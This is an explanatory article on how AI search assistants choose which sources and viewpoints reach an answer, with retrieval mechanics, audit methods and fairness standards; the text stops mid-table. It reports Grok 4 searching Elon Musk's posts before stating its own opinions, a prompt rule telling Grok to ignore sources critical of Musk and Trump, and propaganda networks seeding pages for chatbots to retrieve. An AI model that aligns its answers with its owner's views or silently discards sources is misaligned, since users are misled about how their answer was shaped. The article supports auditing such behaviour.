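# Who decides which viewpoints an AI consults before it answers, and how to check

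## The steps between a question and an AI's answer

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Much of the software around the model runs before the model starts writing. This software may choose the model, add instructions to the question, search the web and pass on a small part of the results. A *selection step* is any step before generation (the writing of the answer) that decides which model answers, what that model sees or what role it takes.

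The choice of sources matters most where people disagree. If a question has one short factual answer, different sets of sources will usually lead to it. But they may lead to different answers on whether the minimum wage should rise. One set of sources may focus on poverty and another on jobs, and an answer drawn from either can be accurate and well sourced. The person who asked sees the answer and some links, but seldom how the sources were chosen.

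The table lists the steps between that question and the answer from an assistant that can search the web. Products skip, repeat or reorder some of these steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What drops out | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The question | The question with standing instructions in front of it | Whatever the instructions rule out | Usually nothing |
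| Router | The question and the conversation so far | One model | The answers other models would have given | Sometimes a model's name |
| Writing searches | The question, perhaps with saved memories and location | One or more search queries | Angles that no query covers | Sometimes the queries |
| Retriever and ranking | The queries and a stock of documents | The top few results | Everything lower in the ranking | Rarely the full list |
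| Opening pages | Titles and short excerpts | The text of a few pages | Pages that looked unpromising from the excerpt | In some products, a list of steps |
| Personas or sub-agents | Parts of the task | Notes, drafts or extracts | Roles nobody assigned, passages a helper skipped | Usually only the combined result |
| Generation | Everything that has reached the model | The answer | Facts the model had and did not use | The answer |
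| Citation | The answer and candidate sources | Links | Sources that shaped the answer without credit | The links |

### Instructions and the choice of model

The model receives a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. These instructions can influence which sources it chooses without naming a viewpoint. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) gave several of the systems they studied a prompt with an instruction to prefer "recent, authoritative sources". On the minimum wage, that wording favours a new government report over an old one, and probably over a pamphlet from a union or a restaurant owners' association. A system prompt can also affect whether the model searches at all. In its *Web search tool* documentation, Anthropic tells developers that they can use the system prompt to make its model,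 Claude, search more readily or prefer to answer directly.

Some products then use a *router*, which sends each question to one of several models. The router OpenAI described for GPT-5 in 2025 chose a model based on conversation type, complexity, need for tools and explicit requests. A *fallback* is a switch to another model after a check flags a request. In both cases one model answers, and nobody sees what the others would have written unless someone asks them the same question.

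### The searches that the system writes

The model may answer from its training alone, or it may search first. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means answering from documents fetched for the question as well as from what the model learned in training. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge. The minimum wage fits both descriptions, because the arguments are old but the wage rates and some of the research are new. If the model does not search, it skips the rest of the pipeline, and its answer depends on the mix of opinion in its training text.

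If the AI does search, it often doesn't send the user's own words. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, looks at the first results and may then send narrower queries. The rewriting may draw on the user's saved memories. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants and ChatGPT searches for vegan ones. That change is harmless enough, but the same mechanism could turn a café owner's question about the minimum wage into a search about labour costs.

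Google uses the term *query fan-out* for a set of related queries that a model generates at the same time. Its guide for website owners gives the example of a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The queries include one for the best herbicides and one for removing weeds without chemicals, which reflect two attitudes to gardening. If the model had left out the second query, the answer could have been a good guide to herbicides, with no sign that anything was missing.

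*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) includes two queries about the economics of a proposed federal minimum wage of $10.10 an hour. Both use figures from the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses proposals for the US Congress. One is about how the proposal would benefit low-income workers and reduce poverty despite some job losses. The other is about the job losses and the costs to small businesses. An assistant that receives the plain question could write either query, or both.

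A search can return only pages in the index, the stock of pages the search company has already collected, however the query is worded. Google shows a page in its AI features only if the page is indexed, can appear in ordinary results with an excerpt, and belongs to a site included in those features through Search Console, its tool for site owners. OpenAI requires sites to let its crawler in. If a newspaper blocks the crawlers, the AI can't consult its articles about wages when it answers.

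### How a retriever chooses documents

A *retriever* ranks documents by how well they match a query and passes on the top few. The older method looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. A newer method is semantic search, which OpenAI describes as finding texts with similar meaning even when they share few or no keywords. Many systems combine the two.

Semantic search compares texts by converting them into numbers. Software first cuts each document into chunks, and a model called an encoder converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Developers train the encoder on texts that belong together, such as questions and the passages that answer them, until the vectors of such texts point in similar directions. The encoder also converts the query into a vector. The retriever then scores each chunk by comparing its vector with the query's, often by multiplying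 the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products. It keeps the *k* chunks with the best scores, where *k* is a number that somebody chose beforehand.

Suppose a vector had only two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns poverty and the second for how much it concerns jobs. (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning.) Article A, on poverty, has the vector (0.95, 0.30). Article B, on job losses, has (0.30, 0.95), and article C, which covers both, has (0.70, 0.70). A query about poverty has the vector (0.90, 0.40). Its score against A is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.975. Against C it is 0.91, and against B 0.65. With *k* = 2, the model receives A and C. If the query's two numbers were swapped, so that it concerned jobs, the model would receive B and C.

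The retrieval score measures only how similar a page is to the query. It gives no credit for adding a second viewpoint, so two near-copies of one article can both be selected. Some systems add a reranker, another model that examines the first results more closely, but it cannot recover a page that the first pass dropped.

By default, the file search tool that OpenAI offers to developers splits documents into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 400 tokens. It represents each chunk as a vector of 256 numbers and passes on at most 20 chunks, or 16,000 tokens, however large the archive is. Developers can adjust how much the search weighs meaning against keywords. They can also set a minimum score for chunks, though OpenAI warns in its *Retrieval* guide that a higher minimum may exclude useful ones.

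An encoder turns text of any length into a vector of fixed length, a bottleneck that the survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) connects to several kinds of retrieval failure. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) draws on learning theory to show that the length of the vectors limits how many different top-*k* sets a retriever can return. No setting removes this limit. Suppose four articles sit at the north, east, south and west points of a circle, and a query, which can point in any direction, returns the two nearest. East or west is always closer to the query than the farther of north and south, so no query can return north and south together, even if a fair-minded editor would print those two side by side. Longer vectors allow many more combinations, but a large archive contains vastly more than they allow.

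### Personas and helper models

Some systems use an *orchestrator*, a program or model that splits a task among several model calls, tools or personas and combines the results. A *persona* is a role or point of view that a model's instructions assign to it. For a question about the minimum wage, an orchestrator might have one call answer as a labour economist and another as the owner of a small shop, then merge the two answers. Choosing the roles is also a way of choosing viewpoints. If no role represents a teenager looking for a first job, that point of view enters only by chance. Merging can also remove disagreements between the drafts.

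A helper model can narrow the evidence in a less obvious way. Singha Roy and colleagues describe QUEST, an open research agent that receives only extracts from the pages it visits. A separate model reads each page and returns an extract based on QUEST's goal for that visit. If the goal is to find evidence that a higher minimum wage reduces poverty, a paragraph about lost jobs on the same page may never reach the model that writes the answer. Anthropic lets Claude do something similar by writing a short program that filters search results before they enter its context window, the text a model can take in at one time.

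### Pages found, pages read and pages cited

An assistant's sources fall into three sets that people often confuse. Pages found are the results a search returned, usually as titles with short excerpts. Pages read are those the system opened to get more of their text. Pages cited are those the answer links to.

*CORE* (2026), a paper on search by research agents, describes the separate tools that an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch uses to find and read documents. The search tool shows each document's title and up to 512 tokens from the start of a passage. A second tool, for visiting documents, processes up to 95,000 tokens of each. The agent therefore chooses what to read based on a title and the opening of a passage. If an article begins with job losses and doesn't reach poverty until its second page, it will look like an article about job losses.

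A system can cite a page from its search excerpt without opening it, as Singha Roy and colleagues point out, so a citation does not show that the system read the page. Google wrote in a May 2026 version of *AI features and your website* that its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response, so the system can add a link after it has started the answer. Some statements are not based on any page. Asta, a research assistant from the institute Ai2, labels these "LLM memory", according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026).

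Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, put the problem formally. (Their company sells measurements of this kind.) They call a source admitted if it is among those from which the system generates the answer. Analysts like to write the chance of citation as a product:

P(cited) = P(admitted) × P(cited, given admitted)

The equation holds only if every cited source was also admitted. An outsider cannot check this from the list of links alone, because the system produces that list along with the answer. The list shows which sources the system credited, but a source missing from it can still have shaped the text.

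A better record is a *trace*, which lists the steps a system took, such as its searches, the pages it opened and the model that answered. How much of one an outsider gets depends on the provider:

- OpenAI gives developers separate entries for searching, opening a page and looking for text within it. It also offers a field of sources, often longer than the list of citations. Its guide describes that field in one sentence as all the addresses retrieved and in another as those the model consulted, which blurs found and read.
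- Google returns the queries and the cited pages to developers who connect its Gemini models to search, without a full list of results. Its Deep Research service returns only the report and its links.
- Anthropic returns the title and address of each result but encrypts the page content. Developers can have the results of filtered searches left out of the response.

Ordinary users get less. The Sources button in ChatGPT opens a list that mixes cited sources with what OpenAI calls "other relevant links".

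### Why a system cannot read everything

The first constraint is how much text the model can take in at once. OpenAI limits the context window for web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models that can take in more. A 95,000-token document would fill nearly three quarters of it.

Searching also takes money and time. Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 searches and notes that a comparative question can take ten or more. At that rate, a million such questions would cost at least $100,000 in search fees. Developers also pay for the text of the results, which counts as model input both during the search and in later turns of the conversation. Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches after a free monthly allowance. A long research report can take several minutes. OpenAI says that returning fewer results from its file search tool saves tokens and time but may make the answer worse.

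Even if all these limits vanished and a model read every page ever written about the minimum wage, the user would still want only a few paragraphs. Something has to decide which facts go into them, so no system can meet a demand that it not select at all.

### How true sentences make a one-sided answer

*Framing* is the choice of which facts and aspects of an issue to present. The CBO document behind the queries above projected that a $10.10 minimum wage would lift nearly a million people out of poverty and eliminate about 500,000 jobs. An answer could include only one of these figures and still be faithful to the document and link to it. A reader who sees only the poverty figure will probably think better of the proposal than a reader who sees only the jobs figure.

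Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, call this *informational bias*, a slant that comes from which facts an account includes, leaves out or emphasizes, even if all of them are accurate. Emphasis is the easiest part to overlook. An answer can contain both figures and still be slanted, for instance by giving the poverty estimate a paragraph and the job estimate a subordinate clause.

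A fact-checker who goes through either answer sentence by sentence and opens every link will find nothing to correct, because the problem is a missing figure. Lai and colleagues argue that detecting such omissions requires comparing different selections of facts, so the checker needs to know what the answer could have included. The figure could have been lost at almost any step. Perhaps no search query covered it, or the retriever ranked it twenty-first and passed on only the top twenty results. A helper model may have cut it from an extract, or the answering model may have received it and left it out.

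## Finding out who set the selection rules

An assistant may leave out a viewpoint because of a rule somebody wrote, a tendency the model developed in training, or a lack of material on the web expressing that viewpoint. An auditor who wants the selection changed needs to know whom to ask. At least six parties can influence the selection.

| Who | Means of influence | Evidence that would point to them |
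|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Training, system prompts, choice of search tools | A published or leaked prompt; the same behaviour in every product built on the model |
| The company deploying the model | Its own system prompt, lists of allowed or blocked sites | The behaviour stops when an auditor uses the same model without the company's additions |
| The search supplier | Its index and its ranking | The supplier's own engine returns the same slanted list for the same queries |
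| Publishers | Blocked crawlers, licences, pages written to be cited | A site's public list of blocked crawlers; citations that jump after a deal or a rewrite |
| Outsiders | Masses of pages on a topic, or a few pages on a neglected one | Near-identical pages on many sites; links that turn up only where other coverage is thin |
| The person asking | Wording, language, saved memories | Different sources when only the wording or the language changes |

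### Companies, search engines and publishers

When a company builds its assistant on another developer's model, the company's influence on the answers is fairly easy to test. Suppose a restaurant chain's assistant never mentions poverty when staff ask about the minimum wage. An auditor can put the same question to the same model through the developer's programming interface, without the chain's instructions. If the answers mention poverty over several runs with the same search settings, the chain's additions probably caused the omission.

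Blocking lists of sites can be very effective. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index describes testing a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude Sonnet 5. The list reduced the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one.

The search supplier's influence is harder to isolate. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the sites that four AI systems cited with the sites in Google's top ten results for each of 1,000 consumer questions, such as which smartphones are most reliable. Overlap is the number of shared sites divided by the number of different sites across both lists. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which used Google's search, had an average overlap of 11.1%. Two lists of ten sites with two in common would have the same overlap (2 ÷ 18 = 0.111).

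The model probably writes its own queries and then picks among the results, so an auditor who types the user's question into Google may be looking at the wrong list. A better check is to run the queries from the trace on the supplier's search engine and see whether the viewpoint is already missing from the results.

Anyone can check whether a publisher blocks crawlers, because sites list the ones they turn away in a public file called robots.txt. Licences are harder to check. A licence lets an AI company use a publisher's articles, usually for payment, and the contract may or may not promise that the assistant will favour them. The announcement of a deal isn't enough to establish whether it does. A jump in citations soon after the deal takes effect, with no such jump for rivals that cover the same stories, would be stronger evidence of favouring, although better access alone could also cause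 it.

Some publishers write pages for AI systems to cite, which is called answer engine optimization or generative engine optimization. Sellers have an obvious interest in doing this. When Chen and colleagues tested questions from people ready to buy electronics, 52% to 68% of the AI systems' citations were to companies' own sites. The systems also favoured newer pages. In consumer electronics, the median page that Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited was 62 days old, compared with 130 days for Google's results. The comparison does not test whether newness is the cause, though a publisher might conclude that a fresh date attracts citations. Testing this would require changing a page's date and nothing else, which the publisher can do but an outside auditor usually can't.

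The person asking can also change which sources the AI uses, sometimes without meaning to, by how they word the question. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots on the war in Ukraine. Sources tied to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted questions, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded material to support a fixed opinion.

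These percentages don't isolate the effect of wording, because the questions often differ in subject too. The neutral question about refugees is about how European states support them, while the most loaded one is a request for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. A search on terrorist plots would find different pages whatever the asker's opinion. A cleaner check is a *paired test*, in which the tester sends two versions of a question that differ in one feature and compares the results.

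### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, repeated a question that others had tried: whom did it support in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, in one word? The trace contained a web search for Musk's stance. It also contained a search of X, Musk's social network, for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

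The data scientist Jeremy Howard had documented the behaviour first. In his test, 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*. Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk’s Opinions Before Answering ‘Sensitive’ Questions* lists 29 posts by Musk and 35 web pages, also 64 in total. If all 29 posts are among the 54, then 25 of the web pages also concerned Musk's views.

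Other testers checked which questions made Grok search for Musk's views. It did so for questions about abortion and US immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The news agency AFP found that most of its questions produced no reference to Musk, as eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports. The exceptions included whether we should colonize Mars and whom Grok supported for mayor of New York. To answer the question about the mayor, Grok studied the polls, then looked through Musk's latest posts and found nothing about the election there. It still remarked that the candidate Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage could conflict with "Elon's vision".

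Willison asked Grok to repeat its system prompt, the most obvious place for an instruction to consult Musk's views, and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. For controversial questions that needed a search, the prompt called for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders", but Grok still searched for Musk's opinion.

Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so when a question called for its own opinion, it searched for his. He then changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", and Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments on both sides instead of the single word he had requested. If a hidden instruction had covered controversial subjects, it should have applied to both wordings. In the Daily Herald's *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s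 views before answering questions*, computer scientist Talia Ringer similarly suggests that Grok interpreted "you" as xAI's leadership.

This is good investigative work, but it rests on little data. Willison reports only one run of the second wording, and the results of the first varied. Another user who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". The Mars question doesn't quite fit either, since it isn't about what Grok thinks. But colonizing Mars is a central goal of Musk's company SpaceX, so his posts would be a natural source on it.

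On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison. The company wrote that, when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". The repair had begun by 13 July, when xAI wrote in a comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", The Decoder reports. Two days later the prompt also contained an instruction to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) records another new instruction not to search the web or X when a question concerns Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences.

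The repair shows how fixing a written instruction differs from fixing an inferred habit. Deleting a written instruction should end the behaviour, but a habit from training has no line to delete, so xAI had to add an instruction against it and promise to change the model. A habit may also come and go with small changes in wording, as this one did.

None of this proves that the habit was an accident. A company could train a model to favour the company's owner without leaving any sign of it in the prompt. Before Grok 4's release, VentureBeat reported that xAI's published prompts for Grok included an instruction to "directly draw from and emulate Elon's public statements and style". That instruction may have influenced Grok 4's training, or the two may be unrelated.

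### A written rule at xAI and a disputed one at Google

In February 2025, users who read the public system prompt of an earlier version of Grok found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee, who he said had made it without asking anyone. He also said the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. When Fortune magazine asked, Grok answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

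An auditor can learn more from the wording of that one line than from hundreds of test questions. It identifies the two people concerned and applies to Grok's sources, not its answer. Grok could therefore have followed it and still given an accurate answer with real links, without readers knowing that it had discarded the critical pages. The wording doesn't show who was behind the change. We have only Babuschkin's word that an employee acted alone and that Musk had no part in it. An auditor can still hold xAI responsible, because the line was in xAI's prompt.

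The evidence for a written rule is weaker in the case of Google's image generator, which people often cite as another example. In February 2024, about three weeks after launch, Google stopped its Gemini app from making images of people because some were inaccurate or offensive. The popular explanation is that the app added words about ethnicity or gender to users' requests before passing them to the image model. This was technically possible because the feature used a separate image model, Imagen 2.

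Google's account is vaguer. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blames "our tuning to ensure that Gemini showed a range of people", which failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. "Tuning" could mean further training, changed instructions or both. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the results had "shown bias" and promised new product guidelines and a better launch process, according to an NPR report that Michigan Public (2024) carried.

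Google admitted that it had tried to influence who appeared in the pictures and that the attempt had gone wrong, but it did not publish a rule. Neither admission confirms that the app rewrote requests. To check that, an auditor would need to compare the text the user typed with the text Imagen 2 received.

### Flooding the web or filling its gaps

Outsiders can influence what an assistant reads even if they have no access to any company's systems. The main dispute is about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that translate and republish Russian material in bulk. Some researchers suspect *LLM grooming*, filling the web with claims so that they end up in models' training data or search results. Others blame *data voids*, topics that reliable outlets have covered so little that a search finds mostly poor sources.

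NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) objects that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions or its coding rules. It also says NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

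They then ran their own test, putting 13 prompts to four chatbots four times in each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 came from prompts about obscure claims, 14 of them from prompts that NewsGuard had used. The prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links. The team argues that if flooding worked, links to the network would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions.

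This is evidence against the idea that volume alone is enough, but it is weaker evidence about intent, because a campaign could deliberately target topics with little coverage. Alyukov and colleagues think that unlikely here, since the network copies material whether or not Western media cover the subject. Lawfare, however, describes deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. Riddle sees no contradiction between the two findings, because propaganda does best on obscure topics, where it has little competition.

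A campaign can also create its own gap by inventing a story. At first the false account is the only one available, because nobody can rebut a story before it appears. On 20 October 2026 a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

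GDI tested gaps directly. It chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore, such as a false report that Russia had captured a Ukrainian village. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large, a French model, in 71% of 128. Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of 5%, but they measured something different. GDI asked only about gaps, and it counted answers that repeated a claim alongside a warning. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 20%.

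The largest of these studies fits neither theory well. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of citations of sources tied to hostile states, far behind overt Russian state media and institutions. Sources tied to hostile states appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the gap theory predicts few of them. They also did not become more common before the vote, as they might have in a coordinated campaign.

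Language made the largest difference. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) found that 34.6% of answers in Russian cited at least one such source, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. The researchers asked the same 54 questions in each language, so this works as a paired test. They mainly blame the way the assistants retrieve sources, which points to developers and search suppliers. The gap theory could still be partly right, because a topic may be well documented in Latvian but have little independent coverage in Russian. Latvia's own Russian-language media probably explain part of the 34.6%, since a comparison with Sweden's election gave 20.9% for answers in Russian.

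An auditor can also remove the suspect sites and ask again. When GDI did this with its list of 191 sites, 10 of 34 answers agreed with the claims in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, too small a difference to mean much. The claims may have reached the model through sites that were not on the list. The think tank Demos warns of people planting false material on respectable-looking sites for chatbots to find, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). A blocklist of known propaganda sites would miss those pages.

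These tests give little support to the idea that the Pravda network can get into ordinary answers by sheer volume. Its pages are most likely to appear where they have little competition. Russian state media openly reach many more answers, especially in Russian.

### Which evidence to trust most

A published or leaked instruction is the best evidence of who set a rule, because it gives the exact wording and can usually be traced to whoever is responsible. But the published text must match the one in use. xAI blamed a prompt for the antisemitic material Grok posted in July 2025, and Willison pointed out that a line of that prompt was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Even a complete prompt doesn't rule out the developer as the source of a rule, since Grok 4's prompt contained nothing about Musk.

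A trace ranks next. Grok's traces showed its searches of Musk's account, which nobody could have found by reading the prompt. A trace is weaker evidence of why the system ran a search, because software logs the searches but the model writes the remarks between them. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a trace in which the model wrote that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". That remark deserves less trust than the search itself. The record can also be incomplete. In GDI's test, Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used.

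The next strongest evidence is a repeated pattern in the answers. It can show how often something happens and what triggers it, but several causes can produce the same pattern. For example, the high rate of Russian state sources in Russian-language answers could come from the index, the ranking or the model's choice among results. A single run isn't enough to establish a pattern. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the village, the answers ranged from saying there was no evidence that it had to stating flatly that it had.

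A model's own account is the weakest evidence. AFP asked Grok whether it had instructions to consult Musk, and Grok replied that this was "not a default or mandated step". The reply was consistent with the prompt but didn't reveal how readily Grok searched for Musk's posts. A model can repeat text in its context, but it has no record of how training shaped its behavior. Willison got Grok's prompt by asking Grok, and a prompt obtained that way is unverified until it matches a copy from the company or from other users.

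## Deciding what a fair selection would look like

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether the federal minimum wage should rise, and the trace shows that it read ten sources. Six argue for a rise, three argue against one, and one is a review with mixed results. A *lean score* is the share of right-leaning items in a set minus the share of left-leaning items, so it runs from -1 (all left) to +1 (all right). If support for a rise counts as left-leaning and opposition as right-leaning, this set scores 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

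The score describes the set, but an auditor can't call the set biased without saying what a fair set would have scored. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no neutral point to measure from, because moderate views are a political position too and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. It also argues that a system can still be more or less neutral. The auditor, like anyone who has to comply with US federal neutrality rules, must therefore choose a standard and defend it.

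The table applies five standards to the ten sources, using invented figures. In a poll, 70% of the public favour a rise, 20% oppose it and 10% are undecided. In a survey of economists, 30% are in favour, 40% against and 30% uncertain. Four of the six favourable sources are campaign pages that repeat the findings of another favourable source.

| Standard | A fair set of ten | Its lean score | Verdict on the actual set |
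|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | As many for as against | 0 | Too favourable to a rise |
| Proportion to public opinion | 7 for, 2 against, 1 mixed | −0.5 | Not favourable enough |
| Proportion to expert opinion | 3 for, 4 against, 3 mixed | +0.1 | Much too favourable |
| Best evidence, whatever its side | Depends on the evidence | Not fixed in advance | Four sources add nothing |
| The asker's own outlook | Mostly against for a worried café owner, mostly for for a union organiser | Positive for the owner, negative for the organiser | Wrong for the owner, about right for the organiser |

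Removing the four campaign pages as repeats leaves two sources for, three against and one mixed. This changes the lean score from negative to +0.17.

### Where each standard works and where it fails

An auditor can check for equal space by counting, without deciding who is right. Equal space suits questions about values, such as how many job losses to accept in return for less poverty, but it works badly on settled factual questions. If someone asks whether human activity causes climate change and half the sources deny it, the question will look open when it isn't, a problem called *false balance*. Somebody also has to list the sides. One opponent of a minimum wage rise may want to keep the wage as it is and another to abolish it, and it isn't obvious that they should count as one side.

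*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found no shift towards false balance in three models when the asker sounded sceptical. Llama's answers were about three times as strong in their support for the scientific consensus when the asker sounded sceptical. However, the test covered only the wording of answers, and an answer can state the consensus firmly even when the model has consulted an even split of sources.

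Selecting viewpoints in proportion to public opinion has democratic appeal, and the auditor can look up the polls, or vote shares for coverage of political parties. But a strictly proportional selection would barely include small groups such as restaurant owners, even though many of them would have to pay the higher wage. Polls also count the opinions of people who have hardly thought about the question. One remedy is a deliberative poll, which asks people for their views after they have studied and discussed an issue. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses such polls to judge how AI models influence their users. In its experiment with 4,088 Americans, conversations with models shifted opinions on 65 policy questions in much the same way as earlier deliberative polls had. This standard is available only for questions that already have a deliberative poll, and it applies to the effect on readers,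 not to the list of sources.

Choosing sources in proportion to expert opinion works well for the climate question, because nearly all the sources would reflect the consensus. But economists who can estimate how many jobs a higher wage would eliminate have no special authority on whether the raise is worth the lost jobs. The auditor must also decide who counts as an expert, and a careful new study that contradicts the consensus would get almost no space.

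Under the best-evidence standard, that study would be selected on its merits. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a system that insists on balance may have to include worse sources. But the best-evidence standard requires somebody to judge quality, and a preference for one side can easily pass as a preference for good evidence. Questions that affect few people may also have little research behind them.

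Choosing viewpoints that match the asker's outlook makes sense when the asker requests it, for instance to prepare for a debate. Fisher and colleagues call this *reflective neutrality* and contrast it with *uniform neutrality*, treating everyone alike. Reflective neutrality is harder to defend when the asker wants agreement. People tend to prefer models that reinforce their views, so a system could give a conspiracy theorist ten pages of conspiracy theories and earn a high satisfaction score. The system may also have to guess the asker's outlook from saved memories or the wording of the question. Uniform neutrality is easier to audit because a paired test can keep the question the same and change only the asker, though an assistant that gave everyone the same one-sided list would pass that test.

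The standards fail on different questions, so an auditor can reasonably use more than one. For the minimum wage, the best evidence is a good standard for judging how many jobs would be lost, but a range of views is a better standard for judging whether the policy is worth it.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways an AI model can be pluralistic, meaning it represents people with different values and perspectives. The definitions are about a model's answers, but each implies a rule for selecting sources.

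A model is *Overton-pluralistic* if it presents every reasonable answer to a question and no others. (The Overton window is the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.) An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The corresponding rule for selecting sources is to find at least one good source for every reasonable answer and none for the others. The number of sources for each answer doesn't matter beyond that. The ten sources on the minimum wage would pass unless they missed a reasonable alternative, such as using taxes to top up low wages.

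The "or" in that definition can let in a false belief simply because many people hold it, unless somebody adds a further restriction. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly defined window can lead to false balance. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that models struggled to do this at the time.

*Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a viewpoint that someone has specified, so the AI should consult the best sources for that viewpoint. Somebody has to decide which viewpoints to allow. Broad labels also encourage stereotypes. "Conservative", for example, covers people who would abolish the minimum wage and people who would raise it.

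*Distributional pluralism* means that a model is as likely to give each answer as the members of a chosen population are. The definition applies across many answers, so it doesn't require each answer to draw on sources in proportion to that population's views, though that is the obvious selection rule. An assistant could match the invented poll perfectly by telling seven people in ten that the wage should rise and two that it shouldn't, yet each of them would hear only one side. An auditor could not tell from a single answer whether the assistant met this standard.

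Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. Suppose 5% of the population hold a view that has some evidence behind it. Overton pluralism would include a source for that view in every set of ten sources, while distributional pluralism would include half a source per set on average, perhaps one in every other set.

Matching a population also requires choosing which population to match. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps these figures gets the overall 50% right but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Similarly, an assistant could give readers in two regions each other's mix of sources and still match a national poll.

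Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026. Only four met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism against real people's views, and all four treated the population as a whole. An auditor checking whether a source list covers the range of opinion among low-paid workers will find few tested methods to use.

### An audit of two elections

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) compared one set of results with several baselines. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, they sent neutral questions, such as whom to vote for, to four search engines and two chatbots. Their automated browsers searched from five EU countries and 15 US counties. The researchers then counted which politicians, parties and issues came up in 4,358 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers.

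For the European election, the researchers sorted the parties into five groups, from radical left to radical right. The table shows how often Google and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right compared with each baseline.

| Baseline | How the researchers built it | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
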